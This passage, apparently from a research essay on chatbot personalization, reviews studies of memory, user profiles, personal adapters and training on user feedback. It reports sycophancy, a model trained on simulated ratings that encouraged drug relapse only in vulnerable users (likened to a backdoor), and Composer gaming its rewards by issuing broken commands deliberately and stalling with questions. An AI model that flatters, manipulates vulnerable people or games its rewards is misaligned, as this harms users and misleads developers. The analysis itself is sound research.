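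Much of this preference was harmless, because people often preferred agreement when the user was right. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena could therefore make a model more flattering in conversations where people need to hear that they are wrong, while training on Community Alignment could make it slightly less so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so this part of the study shows only which responses people preferred.

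They did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor flattery. For each value, one set of grading rules encouraged it and another encouraged its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained toward their opposites. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. Grading rules can therefore encourage flattery without mentioning it, though the effect was small even for values selected to produce it.

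For the last part, the researchers changed only the context. They wrote 3,298 messages for simulated people, each designed to invite flattery, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The person's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference.

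This is better evidence of a broad effect from memory than OpenAI had in 2025, although real profiles are messier than these and most questions don't invite flattery. The 7-point increase from profiles and the 3-point difference from training don't show that context matters more, because the experiments used different models and the training result depends on how long training lasted. Profiles and training can both cause the same fault, which can affect anyone who uses the model if it comes from shared weights, but affects the person described if it comes from a profile.

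### Notes that turn up in unrelated answers

Even a private profile can affect many of its owner's conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each with notes about a simulated user in the context. The notes included irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life. A model failed a question if an AI judge found that those facts had improperly affected its answer in any of three attempts.

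Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. Questions about health had the highest failure rate when the notes were about education.

These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that caused failures and gave each model three chances to fail. If the attempts were independent, a model that failed 53% of the questions would have failed in between 22% and 53% of individual replies. When the researchers swapped the notes at random between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so models had the most trouble with notes that seemed related to the question but weren't. A preference about stories is likely to seem related to a eulogy.

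A chatbot can easily avoid this spread if it also ignores notes it should use. GPT-4o failed 13% of the questions about irrelevant notes, but it failed 53% of a separate set of questions that required the notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did better overall, failing 18% of the first set and 2% of the second. A strict search filter eliminated failures from irrelevant notes, but the models then failed 97% of the questions that required a note.

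A gentler remedy is to group the same notes by area of life instead of presenting them as one list, as Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Their best version reduced failures by an average of 8.8% across seven models and kept the notes useful. The writer's note about criticism, for example, might go under "fiction" to signal that it doesn't apply to a funeral.

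### An adapter's effect on unrelated text

Training a personal adapter on one person's facts may change how the model handles everything else that person asks. Li tested this on a model with 1.22 billion weights by training a separate adapter for each of 20 simulated users, then measuring how well each adapted model predicted ordinary text unrelated to the user.

The measure was bits per byte. A byte is one character of plain English text. If the model gives the next piece of text a probability of one half, the error is one bit, and if it gives a probability of one quarter, the error is two bits. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives the average:

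bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

The model's error was 0.730 bits per byte before any changes. The adapters raised it by 1.784 on average, to about 2.51, which lowered the typical probability the model gave to each correct character from 60% to about 18%. Every adapter increased the error, by between 0.44 and 3.74 bits per byte. When Li stored the same facts in rows of the Engram lookup table, the average increase was 0.00005.

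The adapters and the rows are both weights private to one user. They differ so much because an adapter takes part in every calculation, while the model reads a row only when particular words come up.

A chatbot user would probably notice much less damage than the adapter figure suggests, since adapters did less visible harm to stronger models. Li argues that the extra error is still present in those models and its effects are just harder to see. But Li's main measurement comes from a small model and fairly intensive training, with 1,500 steps for each fact. The adapters that Magister and colleagues trained for a larger model caused only small losses of general ability.

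A model may apply the writer's note to a eulogy because it misjudges what the note covers, but an adapter can have side effects without any such misjudgment. It can change an answer about tax law, where the preference is plainly irrelevant, because its weights are still used to compute the answer.

### Several people, one memory

Software keeps memories separate by account, but people sometimes share one. If the writer shares an account with a teenage son, the note asking for blunt criticism may be in the context when the son submits his first poem. The software would be working as designed, but the son could get bluntness he never asked for. His remarks could also enter the profile and soften the replies the writer receives.

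A workplace may want this kind of sharing. A team with a shared memory could store "Use British spelling in client reports" once and have it apply to everyone. Most people would call this an instruction, although only one team member typed it.

Developers could set up the same arrangement in weights. In Li's design, a company's facts and an employee's facts can occupy different rows of one table and work at the same time, unless they have the same trigger words. If two employees both store an answer to "my manager is", the later entry replaces the earlier one, so the first employee could get the name of the second employee's manager. Li's solution is to keep a separate table for each person and load it only for that person's requests.

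Schneider and colleagues keep personal adapters apart in a similar way, by loading only the folder of the user who is asking. They found almost no contamination between users, at most 0.05 on their measure, though they tested only four simulated people. Privacy in these systems depends on the software that loads the personal weights, so a mistake there could give one user another's adapter, just as a mistake in a memory feature could give one user another's notes.

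The same remark can also affect both the writer and other users, as when ChatGPT saves a request as a memory and OpenAI later trains on the chat. In a recommender, a system that chooses what to show people, both effects can happen almost at once. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one that adds each user's actions to a personal history and also uses them to train a model that serves everyone. The history includes up to 1,000 events from the last 72 hours, and the company sends out updated shared weights every 10 minutes.

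### Shared weights that treat some users differently

Training on pooled ratings can change replies differently for different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged the harmful behavior.

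The researchers repeated the cycle of rating and training several times. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

A simplified version of the reward shows why. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes averages 1. Training therefore rewards harming the vulnerable users, even though the gain is only 0.02.

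The model used the same weights for everyone and did not need a separate adapter for each person. The description in the context determined which behavior appeared. The effect persisted when the researchers stopped telling the model that the vulnerable users were gullible, which means the model could use other cues.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a trained behavior that appears only after a particular cue. They suggest that a memory feature could supply the cue. A person's stored profile might then trigger harmful behavior that nobody else sees. Neither the weights nor the profile would be enough alone to produce it, so it would be misleading to say that either one stored the influence.

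Such narrow effects are also hard to find. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days partly because the behavior was widespread. A model that encouraged only one user in fifty might have stayed in use much longer.

The experiment is now two years old, and language models played the users, so it does not show how often commercial training has this result. Harmful behavior also increased in other models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. The researchers expected separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse, because training could then fit each person's weaknesses directly.

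### Products that learn from the day's users

In most chatbots, a user's reaction takes a long time to affect other people's conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers usually do feedback training in large stages before releasing a model. In Cursor, a code editor, one user's reactions affect what others see much sooner.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. A programmer who rejects suggestions all morning may therefore slightly change the suggestions other users see that afternoon.

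The company decides what those rejections mean. In a simplified example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of success. Programmers supply the data the model uses to estimate that chance, but they don't choose the 25% threshold by rejecting suggestions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

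By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version every five hours. In one test, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and slightly more of the model's edits stayed in their code.

Fast retraining can also spread habits that no user wanted. At one stage, the company left failed commands out of the training data, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Both habits came from the way the company turned users' behavior into rewards, and the company changed the rewards after it found the problems.

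Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for individual organizations. Each version's weights would serve more than one person but not the public. An employee's habits could then shape the help colleagues get, much as a line in a team's shared memory would.

### Who may decide, and who is responsible

These cases give every combination of storage and scope:

| Influence | Where it is | Does it reach other people? | Does it reach the user's unrelated chats? |
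|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Context | Yes, everyone who uses the app | Yes |
| Saved memory | Context | Only people who share the account | Often, if the model misjudges its relevance |
| Personal adapter | Weights | No, if the software loads the right one | Yes, though strong models may show little harm |
| Engram rows | Weights | No, if each person has a separate table | Only where the trigger words appear |
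| Training on pooled ratings | Weights | Yes, sometimes mainly people of one kind | Yes |

Per-user scope does not seem to decide whether something is instruction or training. If it did, hidden instructions would be training and a private adapter would be instruction, and neither seems right. A sign at a swimming pool that forbids running is an instruction to every swimmer, and a piano teacher with a single pupil is still training that pupil. A defender of the three-property thesis can say that scope is only one of three criteria. But in these examples narrow scope does not seem to count toward instruction at all, since the sign would not become more of an instruction if the pool had only one swimmer.

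Scope matters more for deciding who may influence a chatbot. The writer is entitled to decide how it discusses the writer's own stories, but nobody has given the writer a say over how it discusses a stranger's. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit everyone and promised users more ways to adjust their own chats. It also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on the shared defaults. The remedies differ because one person has the right to settle a private preference, while a shared default needs some fair way of weighing many people's wishes.

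Scope could affect whether something is an instruction at all in one way, because an instruction needs a sender with some standing to give it. A diner has no standing to order soup for every table, and the waiter should ignore such a request. If a software fault put the writer's note into a stranger's chat, the note would likewise have no authority there. One might say that it was an instruction only in the writer's chats.

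Even so, the note would not have become training. Applying an instruction too widely can take away its authority, but does not turn it into a disposition. The stranger's chatbot would be acting on a misdirected message, and it would stop as soon as the software removed the note.

Responsibility also depends partly on scope, because people can more easily foresee and correct effects on their own conversations. If the note about criticism spoils the writer's eulogy, the writer can guess the cause and delete the note, but the son who shares the account may not know the note exists. The writer knew the son used the account, and so is partly responsible for the response his poem gets. The company is also partly responsible if it offered no way to keep their memories separate.

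The experiment with vulnerable users shows why narrow scope is not enough to make users responsible. Suppose a real chatbot learned from vulnerable users' ratings to encourage their drug use, while everyone else still got good advice. The people affected would be those who had pressed thumbs-up, or others much like them. But they would not have asked for a chatbot that looked for signs of weakness, and they could not have known that their ratings would produce one. The company chose to train on those ratings, and only it could have compared the replies that different users were getting.
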